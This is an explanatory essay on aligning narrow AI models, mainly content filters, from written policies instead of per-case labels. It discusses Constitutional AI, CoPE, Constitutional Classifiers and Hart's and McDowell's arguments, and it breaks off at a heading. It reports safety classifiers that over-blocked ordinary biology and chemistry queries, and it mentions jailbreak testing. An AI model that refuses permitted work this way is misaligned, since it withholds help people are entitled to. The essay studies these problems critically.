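# Aligning Narrow AI Models from Written Principles Instead of Case-by-Case Labels

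## What counts as coarse guidance, and what a narrow model is

Aligning an AI model means getting it to behave as the people responsible for it want. When the model does one job, such as filtering comments, sorting images or moving a robot, its makers have usually collected human judgements on thousands of individual cases and trained the model to reproduce them. They could instead state what they want as a general policy or principle and let that settle the individual cases. Guidance can also fall anywhere between a judgement on one case and a principle that covers them all.

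Suppose a bicycle repair forum has a rule against demeaning people, and its moderators want a small model to decide which comments break it. A member posts a photo of a wheel she has rebuilt, and another replies, "Not bad, for a girl." The moderators can guide the model at any of six levels of detail, listed here from finest to coarsest.

| Grain | What the moderators supply |
|---|---|
| Marks on parts of a comment | They highlight "for a girl" as the words that do the demeaning |
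| A verdict per comment | They mark the whole comment as breaking the rule |
| A verdict per batch | They report that 3 of Tuesday's 100 comments broke the rule, without saying which |
| A rule of thumb | "Criticise the repair as hard as you like, but leave out what kind of person did it" |
| A written policy | Several pages that define demeaning remarks and list exceptions, for instance for members who quote an insult in order to report it |
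| A bare principle | "Do not demean people" |

Researchers have worked at each of these levels of detail. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) collected the two finest for 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Three crowdworkers classed each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority choice became the label. Where the majority chose hateful or offensive, workers also highlighted the words that justified their choice. They highlighted about five and a half words per post, while the average post in the whole collection has 23 words or word-pieces. Models trained on the highlighted words as well as the labels showed less unintended bias against the communities that hate speech targets, presumably because a model trained only on labels can learn to treat a community's name as offensive in itself.

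Learning from verdicts on batches is called learning from label proportions. *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of elections, where individual votes are secret but the result for a region is public. The goal is still a model that classifies single items. In the common method, the model scores every item in a batch, and training adjusts it until the average score is close to the known share, which is 0.03 for Tuesday's hundred comments. Many different choices of three comments would give the same average, so one batch provides little information about individual comments, and the model has to learn from many batches of different make-up. Real batches are also seldom random draws (neighbours tend to vote alike), and in the paper's experiments, methods that assume random batches did worse when that assumption failed.

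*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) classes rules of thumb, along with principles and constraints, as descriptive feedback. Its example is a household robot whose owner explains that a certain type of wooden surface always needs a special cleaner. In the paper's formal scheme, a piece of feedback attaches a value to a target, which is a set of possible behaviours. A verdict targets one observed behaviour, while a rule can target every behaviour with a certain feature, including behaviours that nobody has seen yet. This breadth makes rules both attractive and worrying. The paper treats granularity as a spectrum, and the six grains used here are likewise only convenient divisions of one.

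Coarse guidance can be long. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted the words in large platforms' moderation policies and found 3,014 for the social network Bluesky and 26,298 for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. They divide each policy into descriptions of the labels (what to detect), a rationale (why) and details of enforcement (how). All of this is coarse guidance because it was written for the task as a whole, not case by case. At the short extreme, in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked whether general-purpose language models can learn general ethical behaviour from a single written principle.

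### Models, labels and scores

A narrow model is built or fine-tuned for a single task. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists ranking search results, classifying animal species and playing chess as examples of narrow AI, and contrasts it with general-purpose AI, which can perform a variety of tasks. A narrow model can be of any size or origin. For example, a general-purpose language model becomes narrow once it is fine-tuned to filter comments.

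A label is a human verdict on one input or output. A specification is a general statement of the wanted behaviour, in words or rules, that does not mention the individual cases the model will handle. The rule of thumb, the written policy and the bare principle are all specifications. A verdict on a batch is also coarse guidance because it covers many cases at once, but it is not a specification because it refers to particular comments.

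*From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023), a survey about large general-purpose models, distinguishes a specification from feedback on behaviour by whether the standard is stated. A specification states the standard but leaves open how to apply it. Feedback on behaviour shows what people prefer without stating the standard, so the model has to infer it from a limited number of examples that also reflect the annotators' biases and contradictions.

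The interpreter is whatever turns a specification into verdicts on cases. Today it is usually a large language model, or a vision-language model where the cases include images. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes an older pipeline in which the interpreters were people. Platforms turned their policies into guidelines, annotators applied the guidelines to examples, and a classifier learned from the resulting labels. Many "label-trained" filters have therefore always been based on a written policy.

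A distribution shift is a difference between the cases in a model's training data and the cases it is used on. One would occur if the bicycle forum opened a section on politics, or if its members started using an insult that doesn't appear in any training comment.

Most of the experiments on filters report their results as precision, recall and F1. Say that 30 of 1,000 comments break the forum's rule, and that the filter flags 40 comments, 20 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged comments that really break the rule, is 20/40 = 0.50. Its recall, the share of rule-breaking comments that it flags, is 20/30, or about 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

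F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.67 / (0.50 + 0.67) ≈ 0.57

Plain accuracy would mislead here, because a filter that never flags anything is correct on 970 of every 1,000 comments. An ordinary average of precision and recall would also mislead. Majumdar and colleagues measured the performance of Bluesky's own moderation system on a random sample of 1,000 posts, of which human annotators judged 2.7% unsafe. The system flagged no safe posts but missed nearly nine in ten unsafe ones, giving it a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12. The ordinary average of those two scores is 0.56, which looks respectable, but the F1 is only 0.22.

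### Three routes from a text to a model

A specification does nothing to a narrow model until someone connects the two. One way is to build it into training as a rule or constraint. The developers write it as a formula and add it to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = loss on the labels + λ × (how far the model breaks the rule)

where λ sets the weight of the rule. The forum's moderators might require that a comment get the same score whichever sex it mentions. Training can enforce that on comments without labels, by swapping "girl" for "boy" and penalising any change in the score. Matching the known share of a batch works in the same manner, with the share as the constraint. The drawback is that somebody has to translate the words into a formula, which is easy for a swap and very hard for "demeaning".

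The second route turns the text into training data. A teacher model writes or labels examples based on the text, and a student model, usually a smaller one, trains on them. In *Enabling Classifiers to Make Judgements Explicitly Aligned with Human Values* (2022), Bang, Yu and colleagues used this method to train classifiers to detect sexism. They wrote 38 values, two opposed ones for each of 19 categories of sexism, and had a language model with 175 billion parameters write comments to fit them. From the output they built a set of 10,722 samples, which they used to train students of 12 to 125 million parameters. The best student reached an F1 of 0.74 (averaged over the possible verdicts), against 0.55 for the large model when it judged comments directly, given 20 examples. People still supplied ten labels for each value as patterns for the teacher.

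The model can also read the text each time it decides. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the task as estimating the probability that a piece of content C violates a policy P. The system then compares that probability with a threshold. Here the interpreter and the filter are the same model, often a general-purpose one doing a narrow job. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), whose title has become a name for the practice, stresses how easily moderators can update such a system, since they only have to edit the text. The extra reading takes some time, though not much in the one case with figures. In tests by Majumdar and colleagues, an open model called gemma4 processed about 61 posts a minute with Bluesky's label descriptions alone and 49 with the complete policy. Sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem. According to *Case as Judge*,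 even minor changes in a policy's wording or presentation can alter decisions about the same content.

In practice, the routes can be combined. Bang and colleagues trained their students on a teacher's data, but the students also receive a value with each comment, which serves as a one-sentence specification for that decision.

### Human feedback and fine-grained feedback

Methods of this sort are often said to work "without fine-grained human feedback", which rules out only detailed feedback from humans. The clearest example is *Constitutional AI*, in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a general-purpose assistant at the AI company Anthropic to be harmless without any human labels for harm. The human guidance on harm consisted of 16 short principles and a small number of worked examples.

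The training data was far finer-grained than the written principles. For each of 182,831 prompts, the assistant produced two responses, and a separate language model estimated which was better according to one principle drawn at random. This produced more than 11,000 machine comparisons per principle. Another model learned to predict these comparisons, and its predictions served as the reward in reinforcement learning. For helpfulness, the team still used 135,296 human comparisons.

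So the case-by-case feedback was all still there, but it came from a machine. The same is true of the comments the teacher wrote for Bang and colleagues, and of any filter that reads a policy as it runs. Constraints built into training are the exception. When the loss includes a batch's share or a swap test, neither a person nor a machine has to judge individual comments first.

Written principles can still be useful, because human verdicts are slow and expensive and machine verdicts are cheap. But the interpreter has to apply the principles as their writer intended. A moderator who labels comments herself knows what she means by "demeaning". If she only writes "do not demean people", she depends on the interpreter to draw the line where she would. An interpreter that misclassifies "not bad, for a girl" as a compliment will probably misclassify every remark of that kind, whereas the errors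 of a hundred annotators would partly cancel out.

### How a narrow task comes to involve values

No set of rules decides whether a comment demeans somebody the way the rules of chess decide who has won. Bang and colleagues built their experiment on this fact. They counted a comment about women's proper role as sexist under the value "Men and women are equally capable for any role", and as not sexist under the opposed value that biology fits the sexes for different roles. They derived their test labels mechanically from that scheme, without having people judge each comment under each value, so their scores measure consistency with the scheme more than agreement with any particular person's judgment.

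Annotators disagree a lot. Mathew and colleagues report an agreement of 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On 919 posts, the three workers each chose a different class. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports 0.42 for the verdicts in the same collection and 0.49 for the highlighted words, so annotators seem to disagree about the grounds for a verdict about as much as about the verdict itself. It also reports 0.75 for a set of Portuguese comments that two experts sorted into offensive and not offensive. The experts had an easier choice and more training, and it is unclear which of these raised the figure. Some of the disagreement among crowdworkers is surely carelessness. The rest looks like disagreement about what people owe one another, and training a filter on the majority verdict favors one side of it.

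A filter can still take that side without any view on how people should live. Alignment theory describes this difference as one between narrow and ambitious value learning. The researcher Paul Christiano, in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, presents them as two ends of a spectrum. At the ambitious end, an AI system learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them if the person died tomorrow. At the narrow end, it learns the subgoals and instrumental values the person is acting on now, such as getting an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anybody.

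Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, distinguishes ambitious from narrow value learning by the range of situations in which the system behaves well, whereas Christiano distinguishes them by which of a person's goals the system learns. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the ambitious project as learning an explicit utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, from human behaviour. The function is supposed to capture what humans care about, so that a system that maximises it can do better than people would by themselves. Shah's narrow value learning produces the behaviour people want in some narrow domain, with no expectation that it will carry over to novel circumstances. Plain imitation counts as narrow value learning, even if the system represents no values.

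The forum filter is narrow by both definitions, but Shah's proviso about novel circumstances fits it less well. Comments keep changing, and moderators who write down a principle usually hope it will cover remarks nobody foresaw, so they want a little more than narrow value learning offers. Christiano expected effective narrow value learning to make it simpler to control far more capable systems. Ajeya Cotra had a similar idea in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), which proposes practising alignment on models that could outdo people at one fuzzy task.

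There are roughly four views on whether a general written specification can replace labels. The most optimistic is that it can, because a capable interpreter already knows enough about people to apply it. The opposing view is that people can teach values only by judging particular cases, since no text settles the hard ones in advance. A middle position relies mostly on the specification and uses a few labels where the interpreter goes wrong. The fourth view is that neither labels nor specifications determine what a model learns, because many different rules fit either kind of signal equally well.

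## The case that a written specification can replace labels

A new volunteer at the bicycle forum can start moderating after reading the rules and asking about an odd case or two. She doesn't need to study five thousand labelled comments, because she already knows what it is to demean somebody. On the optimistic view, a large language model is now in much the same position. It has learned how people use words like "insult", "joke" and "quote" from an enormous amount of human writing, so the moderators only have to tell it which policy they want and no longer have to teach it those concepts.

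A model trained on a forum's labels learns both what demeaning comments look like in general and where that forum draws the line. Learning the general concept presumably takes most of the labels, although the concept is much the same for every forum. If the interpreter can already recognize demeaning comments, the forum only has to specify its choice of policy, which people can usually do in a few paragraphs.

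Suppose the moderators decide to let friends tease each other. If their filter learned from labels, someone has to find and relabel every old comment whose verdict has changed, then retrain the filter. With a written specification, they add a sentence. A specification also lets a member whose comment was removed quote the sentence she objects to and propose a better one, which would be hard to do with thousands of separate verdicts.

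Labels alone can hide which rule the annotators applied. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) compares published definitions, including two from 2017. One covers language that expresses hatred towards a group or is intended to insult or humiliate its members. The other covers language that demeans a person, explicitly or implicitly, because of some facet of their identity, such as gender. "Not bad, for a girl" meets the second definition regardless of intent, but arguably not the first if its author meant it as praise. A filter trained on the annotators' yes-or-no labels will enforce one of these definitions without anyone having to defend the choice.

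### Giving the classifier a value along with the comment

In 2022, Bang and colleagues made an early direct attempt to act on this view in an experiment on sexism. They wanted ethicists, social scientists and the public to define the values, and engineers to build a classifier that would apply whichever value it was given. The classifier takes a value and a comment and returns "sexist", "not sexist" or, if the value has no bearing on the comment, "not applicable".

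The teacher was OPT-175B, a large language model from Meta. Given a prompt with a value, a verdict and five of the ten human-labelled examples for that value, the model continued the list with new comments. Bang and colleagues paired each comment with both of the opposed values, and with irrelevant values to create examples of the third verdict, so the comment alone never determined the answer.

The best student, with an F1 of 0.744, beat every baseline. The strongest baseline, a small model trained on the human-labelled examples and automatically reworded copies of them, scored 0.588. The experiment shows that written values, a teacher and ten labelled examples per value beat the ten examples alone. No baseline had a large labelled set, so the experiment did not test how the method compares with training on several thousand human labels. When Bang and colleagues removed the human-labelled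 examples from the student's training data, its score fell only to 0.727, although the teacher's prompts still included them.

When a value applies to a comment, the value alone determines whether the correct answer is "sexist" or "not sexist". A student model could therefore ignore the comments and memorise which answer goes with each of the 38 values. It would get every "sexist" and "not sexist" item right and every "not applicable" item wrong. Because the test contains equal numbers of all three, it would have an accuracy of 67% and an F1 of about 0.53. The small models trained only on the human-labelled examples scored close to this, with accuracies of 59% to 65% and F1 scores of 0.52 to 0.55, and may have learned little else. The best student scored clearly higher, with an accuracy of 74% and an F1 of 0.744, so it must have learned something about which comments a value applies to.

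The student models were much worse at applying values not seen in training. Bang and colleagues held back three categories of sexism during training and tested the students on the values for those categories. The best F1 was 0.566, with an accuracy of 58%. That beats every baseline but falls below the 67% accuracy a model could get just by distinguishing condemning values from excusing ones. The students had mostly learned the specific values they were trained on, so a forum that wrote a new one would have needed to train them again.

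The quality of the teacher mattered a great deal. Human reviewers judged 69% of its comments about pay gaps to be both relevant and sexist, but only 25% of those about internalised sexism, and the student did far better on the first category than on the second. Students of smaller versions of the teacher, with 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters, reached only about 0.66. Most students stopped improving beyond about 200 comments per category, probably because the extra comments introduced more errors. These results fit the optimistic view fairly well, since they imply that the method should improve as teachers do.

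### Opposite verdicts on the same comment

A student model would be more useful if it could apply a policy it had never seen. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained such a model with a method they call contradictory example training. CoPE is a language model with 9 billion parameters, which the moderation company Zentropi built on Google's Gemma 2. It takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a 1 or a 0.

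Its training set contains many policies on the same subject that contradict each other. For example, "Not bad, for a girl" is acceptable under a lenient policy that bans only threats, but violates a strict one that bans any remark tying ability to sex. A model that relies on its general sense of what is offensive will get one of the two wrong, and the only reliable way to get both right is to use the policy text. For each of seven subjects, the team wrote a moderate policy and four variants that ranged from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects, they then made three to five small changes to each policy, such as dropping one group from the list of protected groups, which gave 15 to 25 policies for the same content. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), which is about sorting legal communications, similarly replaces 30% of the option names in some of its synthetic training data with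 meaningless codes, so that only the written description identifies the right option.

The method fails if the policies are vague. Given a rule against "offensive content about protected groups", a model can score well by relying on a general notion of offensiveness. Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore wanted policies precise enough that independent readers would reach the same verdicts, and they developed a procedure called binocular labelling to write them. A person drafts a policy, and a language model rewrites it in different words with the same meaning. A moderation tool based on GPT-4 then labels the same content under both versions. People review only the items whose labels differ, correct those labels, and revise the policy where its wording caused the disagreement. They repeat the process until the two versions agree with an F1 above 0.9.

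This saves a lot of human labelling, but it is a weaker test than agreement between independent human readers, because it shows only that GPT-4 interprets a policy the same way when the wording changes. If GPT-4 makes the same mistake with both versions, the labels match, nobody reviews them, and the mistake becomes part of the ground truth.

The table below shows F1 scores for five subjects. Llama 3.1 8B is about the same size as CoPE but was not specially trained to apply policies. The labels are the team's own except in the second row, where they come from Ethos, a public collection of comments.

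| Subject | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Toxicity | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Self-harm | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Harassment | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

CoPE matches or beats the far larger GPT-4o in every test on content and policy variants held out of its training. But most of the test labels come from the same process as the training labels, which gives CoPE an advantage. On Ethos, CoPE has no lead over GPT-4o, and two filters with fixed categories, LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma, come within two points of it.

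The strangest result is for harassment, where GPT-4o flagged only 17% of the violations, though everything it flagged was a violation. A tool built on a closely related model had produced most of the labels from policies that were supposed to leave no room for interpretation. Chakrabarti and colleagues do not know whether inconsistent data or the difficulty of the subject lowered CoPE's own score. Either way, two similar models seem to have interpreted the same kind of policy very differently.

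The team also left out criteria that require guessing an author's intentions or checking whether a claim is true. That would exclude the first of the two 2017 definitions of hate speech, which depends on the speaker's intent. "Do not demean people" would probably not work either, because readers would disagree about too many cases. CoPE is good evidence that a long and careful policy can replace new labels, but it provides little evidence about whether a bare principle could.

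A forum that is willing to write such a policy can change its filter by editing the text, without retraining the model, and two forums with opposite standards can use the same model. Zentropi has since released a successor, *CoPE-B-A4B*, which accepts up to 256,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), several times the length of Meta's moderation policy. In May 2026, ROOST, an organisation that promotes open-source safety tools, added it to a collection of models that already included OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which also takes its policy as text. Engineers at the foundation behind Wikipedia have set up CoPE-B-A4B on an experimental service for detecting policy violations, according to their public task tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator.

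### A new model for each specification

Another option is to build a small student model for each specification and discard it when the specification changes. That used to be impractical, but *Compile by Training* (Deng, Nie and Shieber, 2026) reduced the work to about a minute. One of the paper's examples is a function that sorts email by urgency, so that "Signature needed by EOD" counts as immediate and a newsletter can wait.

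The user describes the function in ordinary language. Two teacher models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, then write about 2,400 pairs of inputs and correct outputs. These pairs are used to train an adapter, a small set of weights added to a shared model with 0.6 billion parameters. The shared model's original weights stay unchanged. Training starts as soon as the first examples arrive, and a typical build took 51 seconds on the fastest hardware. Afterwards, the function runs on the user's computer without the teachers.

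Deng and colleagues' method needs no examples from people. They prompt a model to write diverse examples that follow the specification, whereas Bang and colleagues had to find ten labelled comments per value and try five prompt templates. On a set of difficult specifications, 83.6% of the method's outputs were correct, compared with 22.4% for an earlier method that predicts the adapter in a few seconds without training. The gap is somewhat inflated because Deng and colleagues chose specifications on which the earlier method had never produced an exact match.

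A better teacher again mattered more than additional data. When GPT-5.5 wrote a third of the examples, rather than the smaller teacher writing them all, the share of correct outputs rose from 74.6% to 85.1% with the same number of examples. Increasing the number of examples fivefold, from 1,440 to 7,200, raised the share only from 82.1% to 86.6%.

GPT-5.5 also judged whether the outputs were correct. It agreed with the researchers on 97.7% of 128 cases, so its judgements are probably sound for tasks like extracting links or sorting messages, where a careful reader can usually tell what the specification requires. But a teacher and a judge from the same model family could misread a rule about demeaning remarks in the same way, and the score would not show the error. Deng and colleagues warn that the small model may inherit its teachers' errors.

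### A written constitution in daily use

Anthropic has used this approach on a large scale since 2025. Its Constitutional Classifiers are narrow models that guard Claude, a general-purpose assistant, by judging whether it is about to give dangerous help with weapons. Anthropic trains them from a constitution, a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). For example, the constitution allows a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas (Anthropic, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025).

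The team gives the constitution to a version of Claude that was not trained to refuse harmful requests. This model writes questions across all the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. The team translates and paraphrases the examples to make more, adds harmless questions written by contractors, and trains two classifiers on the result. One checks the user's question, and the other follows the assistant's answer as it appears and can stop it partway.

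The permitted categories are as important as the restricted ones. If every training example about chemicals were harmful, a classifier could succeed by blocking everything about chemistry. Examples about ordinary homework and household products force it to separate harmful requests from harmless ones within the subject. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open classifier whose training data also comes from a constitution, takes this further. Of its roughly 1.26 million examples, 48% are harmless cases that come close to breaking a rule, and only 35% are harmful.

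At first, however, the main problem was blocking too much. The prototype, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and varied the training data more. A later version with a constitution for chemical weapons alone raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Part of that improvement came from the narrower subject, because the new methods mistakenly refused about 1.74% of the time when applied to the original, broader constitution.

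The chemical-weapons version added 23.7% to the compute needed for an answer. In automated tests, the guarded assistant refused over 95% of attempts to get forbidden information, compared with 14% without the classifiers. It also outperformed a system in which a larger model did the classifying from a prompt, with fewer mistaken refusals and less compute. Bang and colleagues had found the same pattern three years earlier, when their small student models outperformed the teacher model's direct judgements. Training on examples generated from a specification seems to work better, at least in these two cases, than asking a large model for each verdict.

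Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced both refusals of harmless queries and computing costs. A very simple classifier, called a probe, screens every conversation using the internal activations that the assistant already computes while it answers. It passes suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier. The probe can raise many false alarms because each one only triggers this second check. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that over a month of real use the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, and that it adds roughly 1% to computing costs. The fortyfold saving reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is relative to an intermediate design that cost 50% more than the 2025 system.

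The largest public test of revising a classifier by rewriting its constitution came in the summer of 2026. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost every question about biology and sent it to a less capable model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), such interventions were a major complaint among developers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, over several weeks, staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They generated new training data from the revised text and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the number of diverted biology questions fell by about 85%.

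This is close to the optimistic view. Experts could dispute the rules because they were in writing, and nobody had to relabel a million old questions. The change still took more work than editing a sentence, since the company had to retrain the classifier and check that it still caught dangerous requests. Anthropic gives no figure for that check, so readers can't tell from the 85% drop in blocking how many dangerous questions now get through. The company also still deliberately diverts questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design because it considers the risk of misuse too high, so getting the classifier to interpret its constitution better would not remove those blocks.

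### Whether the human judgements have only moved

One objection is that all of these methods still depend on human judgements, which they get through the teacher model. OPT-175B learned from human writing, which is full of opinions about what is sexist. The tool that labelled most of CoPE's data runs on GPT-4, which OpenAI trained with a large amount of human feedback. Even Constitutional AI still used human comparisons for helpfulness. If those judgements determine how the teacher applies a policy, the methods still rely on human labels, but the forum can't read or change them.

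The objection is right that the knowledge comes from people's judgements. Defenders of specifications can reply that the new volunteer also learned what "demeaning" means from other people's judgements, over about twenty years, and nobody concludes that the forum must label comments for her. People only had to make the judgements behind a teacher model once, and thousands of tasks can share them. What matters to a forum's three moderators is how many additional labels they need, and that number has fallen from thousands to ten per value, and in some cases to none.

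Language models can also apply a view without adopting it. OPT-175B produced usable training data both for the value that men and women are equally capable and for its opposite. The tool behind CoPE applied strict and permissive policies to the same comments. A teacher model that could only repeat its trainers' opinions would have failed at half of each task. The teacher must therefore be contributing largely the meaning of the words, and a written specification can replace labels only if the teacher does this.

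Still, a teacher model's own leanings can keep it from following the specification. Sharma and colleagues had to use a version of Claude that had not been trained to avoid harm, because the ordinary one would presumably have refused to write many of the examples. Refusals are easy to notice and filter out, unlike a tendency to read "demeaning" a little too broadly. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) addresses this problem by giving models definitions of hate speech that range from narrow to broad. The narrow ones explicitly exclude insults that do not target somebody's identity, so a model that learned a broader definition in training has to set it aside to follow them.

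Adding a written definition to a prompt can raise or lower a model's agreement with existing labels. *To Jev or Not?* (2026), a comparison of models for moderating hate speech, tested this with its own definition. The change in agreement, measured as the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each verdict, ranged from a loss of 8.3 points to a gain of 23.6, depending on the model and the dataset. None of the annotators had used that definition, so a loss need not mean the model made more errors. It may have applied the definition correctly and disagreed with annotators who had a different rule in mind.

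Another result from the same comparison is harder to interpret. Swapping the original definition of hate speech for a different one changed scores by at most 2.1 points on HateXplain posts sorted into three classes. The two definitions may agree about nearly all of those posts, or the models may have mostly used their own notion of hate speech and been little affected by the differences in wording. Contradictory example training would help separate these explanations, because it includes cases on which the policies must disagree.

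The objection is stronger against the claim that text is open to inspection. Anyone can read the forum's policy, but that doesn't show them how the interpreter understands it. Where the policy is silent or vague, the result depends on the interpreter's own judgment, which came from people the forum didn't choose. If the filter removes a joke between friends that the policy plainly allows, a member can't find the cause by reading the policy. Somebody has to check whether the filter's verdicts on actual comments are right.

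## The case that values can only be taught through judgements on particular cases

A moderator checking the filter's verdicts may be quite sure whether it was right to remove a joke, even if the written policy doesn't mention jokes. Opponents of the optimistic view argue that the forum wants its filter to have this ability to judge comments on sight, and that a written policy is only a rough summary of it. They think the way to teach the ability is to show the filter many comments with the moderator's verdicts. Two of the main arguments for this view come from the philosophy of law and from ethics, and both are decades older than language models.

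### Rules with open edges

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is much less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the clear cases the core of the word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. Logic cannot settle a case in the penumbra, because somebody must first decide whether something like a toy car counts as a vehicle, and the rule does not determine the answer.

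Hart argued in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, that more careful drafting would not remove the problem. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, so their own aim is partly unsettled. Whoever banned vehicles from the park preferred quiet to cars, but had not considered whether quiet mattered more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. When the toy car turns up, they have to decide that question for the first time, and deciding it makes their aim more definite. Hart called this feature of rules their open texture.

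The point about unsettled aims is the harder one for the forum. Its moderators wrote "do not demean people" with sneers in mind. Now a member posts a photo of her own wheel with the caption "Not bad, for a girl." The moderators never decided whether the rule covers self-mockery, so there is no decision for an interpreter to recover. A language model will still return a verdict, and the moderators may not notice that it has filled a gap in their policy.

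The people writing a rule could try to fix its meaning in advance. Hart described a judge who defines a vehicle by three features of an ordinary car (it runs on land, carries a person and moves under its own power). The judge must then ban the electric toy car from the park and admit bicycles, regardless of the effect on the park. A forum that defined demeaning remarks as "any remark that ties ability to sex" would likewise remove a useful warning that many women can't fully pull a long-reach brake lever.

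A more sensible reply is to lengthen the policy whenever a hard case appears, for instance by adding a sentence that lets people mock themselves. Hart accepted that further rules reduce doubt, but they cannot remove it, because they also consist of general words. It would still be unclear whether a joke about "us girls" counts as mocking oneself. How much doubt remains depends on the subject. The law can forbid killing by a rule because few circumstances outweigh a death, and the exceptions, such as self-defence, are easy to describe. It cannot list in advance everything that reasonable care requires, so courts work that out case by case. Threats on a forum are probably more like killing in this respect, and demeaning remarks more like failures to take reasonable care.

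Each time the policy grows in this way, the moderators judge a particular comment first and then write the new sentence. Someone who defends teaching by cases can fairly claim that the text only records what the moderators learned from the comment. The optimist can accept this as long as the policy requires dozens of such judgements rather than thousands.

Hart gives the case-by-case view only partial support. He warned against preoccupation with the penumbra, the doubtful cases at a rule's border, since a rule has such cases only if it also has clear ones. He also thought that examples have an open texture, meaning that they too leave some cases unsettled. In *The Concept of Law*, a father takes off his hat in church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy may wonder whether he must use the same hand, or put the hat under the seat. If he were told "every man must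 take off his hat", he wouldn't face most of these questions. In a doubtful case, someone following either a rule or an example must decide whether the new case is sufficiently like the clear one in the relevant respects. Hart's argument therefore shows that written principles will leave some cases unsettled, but not that labels would leave fewer.

Hart's critic Fuller, another legal theorist, attacked the idea of a clear core. He thought Hart treated interpretation as a matter of what single words mean. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) discusses Fuller's counterexample, a truck in perfect working order that stands in the park as a memorial. A truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule covered this one without asking what the rule was for. The same problem arises on the forum when a member repeats an insult in order to report it. This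 is a serious objection to a filter that matches words, but a weaker one to an interpreter that can read reasons, because the moderators can also write down the rule's purpose, as large platforms already do in their policies.

### Good judgement without a code

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, makes a more ambitious claim, about moral judgement as a whole. He starts from the kind person, who reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness. She has to consider people's feelings, but also recognise when the important fact is that somebody else has a right to something. If her knowledge were a code, each of her verdicts would follow deductively from a general principle and the facts of the case. McDowell denies that anyone could write such a code. However subtle the rules, he argues, their author would meet cases where applying them mechanically seemed wrong to her, even though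 she had not changed her mind about anything.

Under the forum's rule of thumb, members should criticise the repair but leave out what kind of person did it. Suppose a member writes, "Congratulations to Ana, the first woman in our club to pass the mechanics' exam." The comment breaks the rule as written, but no moderator would remove it or feel that she had changed her views by leaving it up.

McDowell argues that moral judgements aren't arbitrary just because there is no formula behind them. He uses an example from Wittgenstein, in which a pupil who has learned to "add 2" writes the even numbers correctly up to 1,000 and then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. The pupil's earlier answers fitted both the rule and whatever he was really doing. Even in arithmetic, a stretch of correct answers doesn't guarantee the next one, and neither does the pupil's ability to recite the rule. People continue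 in the same way because they share a sense of what counts as the same, and McDowell argues that moral judgement rests on this shared sense too.

McDowell adds that a pupil who sees what to do in a few instances, and hears some talk about why, can then manage new cases alone. This is remarkable, but it would be no less so if the pupil had guessed a universal formula from so little. He holds that any general statement of how to live is approximate, and that the examples come with an unspoken "and so on" that only a listener who has caught on can understand.

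The argument is almost as strong against training on labels as it is against codes. Five thousand labelled comments don't determine the next verdict, just as the pupil's first 500 numbers didn't determine the 501st. McDowell's pupil needs only a few cases because he shares a human nature and a way of life with his teacher, while a small classifier trained from scratch shares neither. A large language model has at least learned from the writing of people who share both, but the only way to find out whether that is enough is to test whether it handles new comments as the moderators would.

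McDowell also argues against applying rules mechanically. A sensible volunteer who read the rule of thumb would leave Ana's congratulations alone, and a good language model probably would too. A defender of written policies can therefore accept that nobody can codify good judgement and reply that a policy was never meant to be a code. On this view, a policy is closer to the "talk about why" that accompanies McDowell's examples. This reply seems right, but it makes the policy depend on the reader's judgement, and a moderator who finds that judgement slightly wrong will have to point to a particular comment to explain the mistake.

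### Principles that everyone accepts

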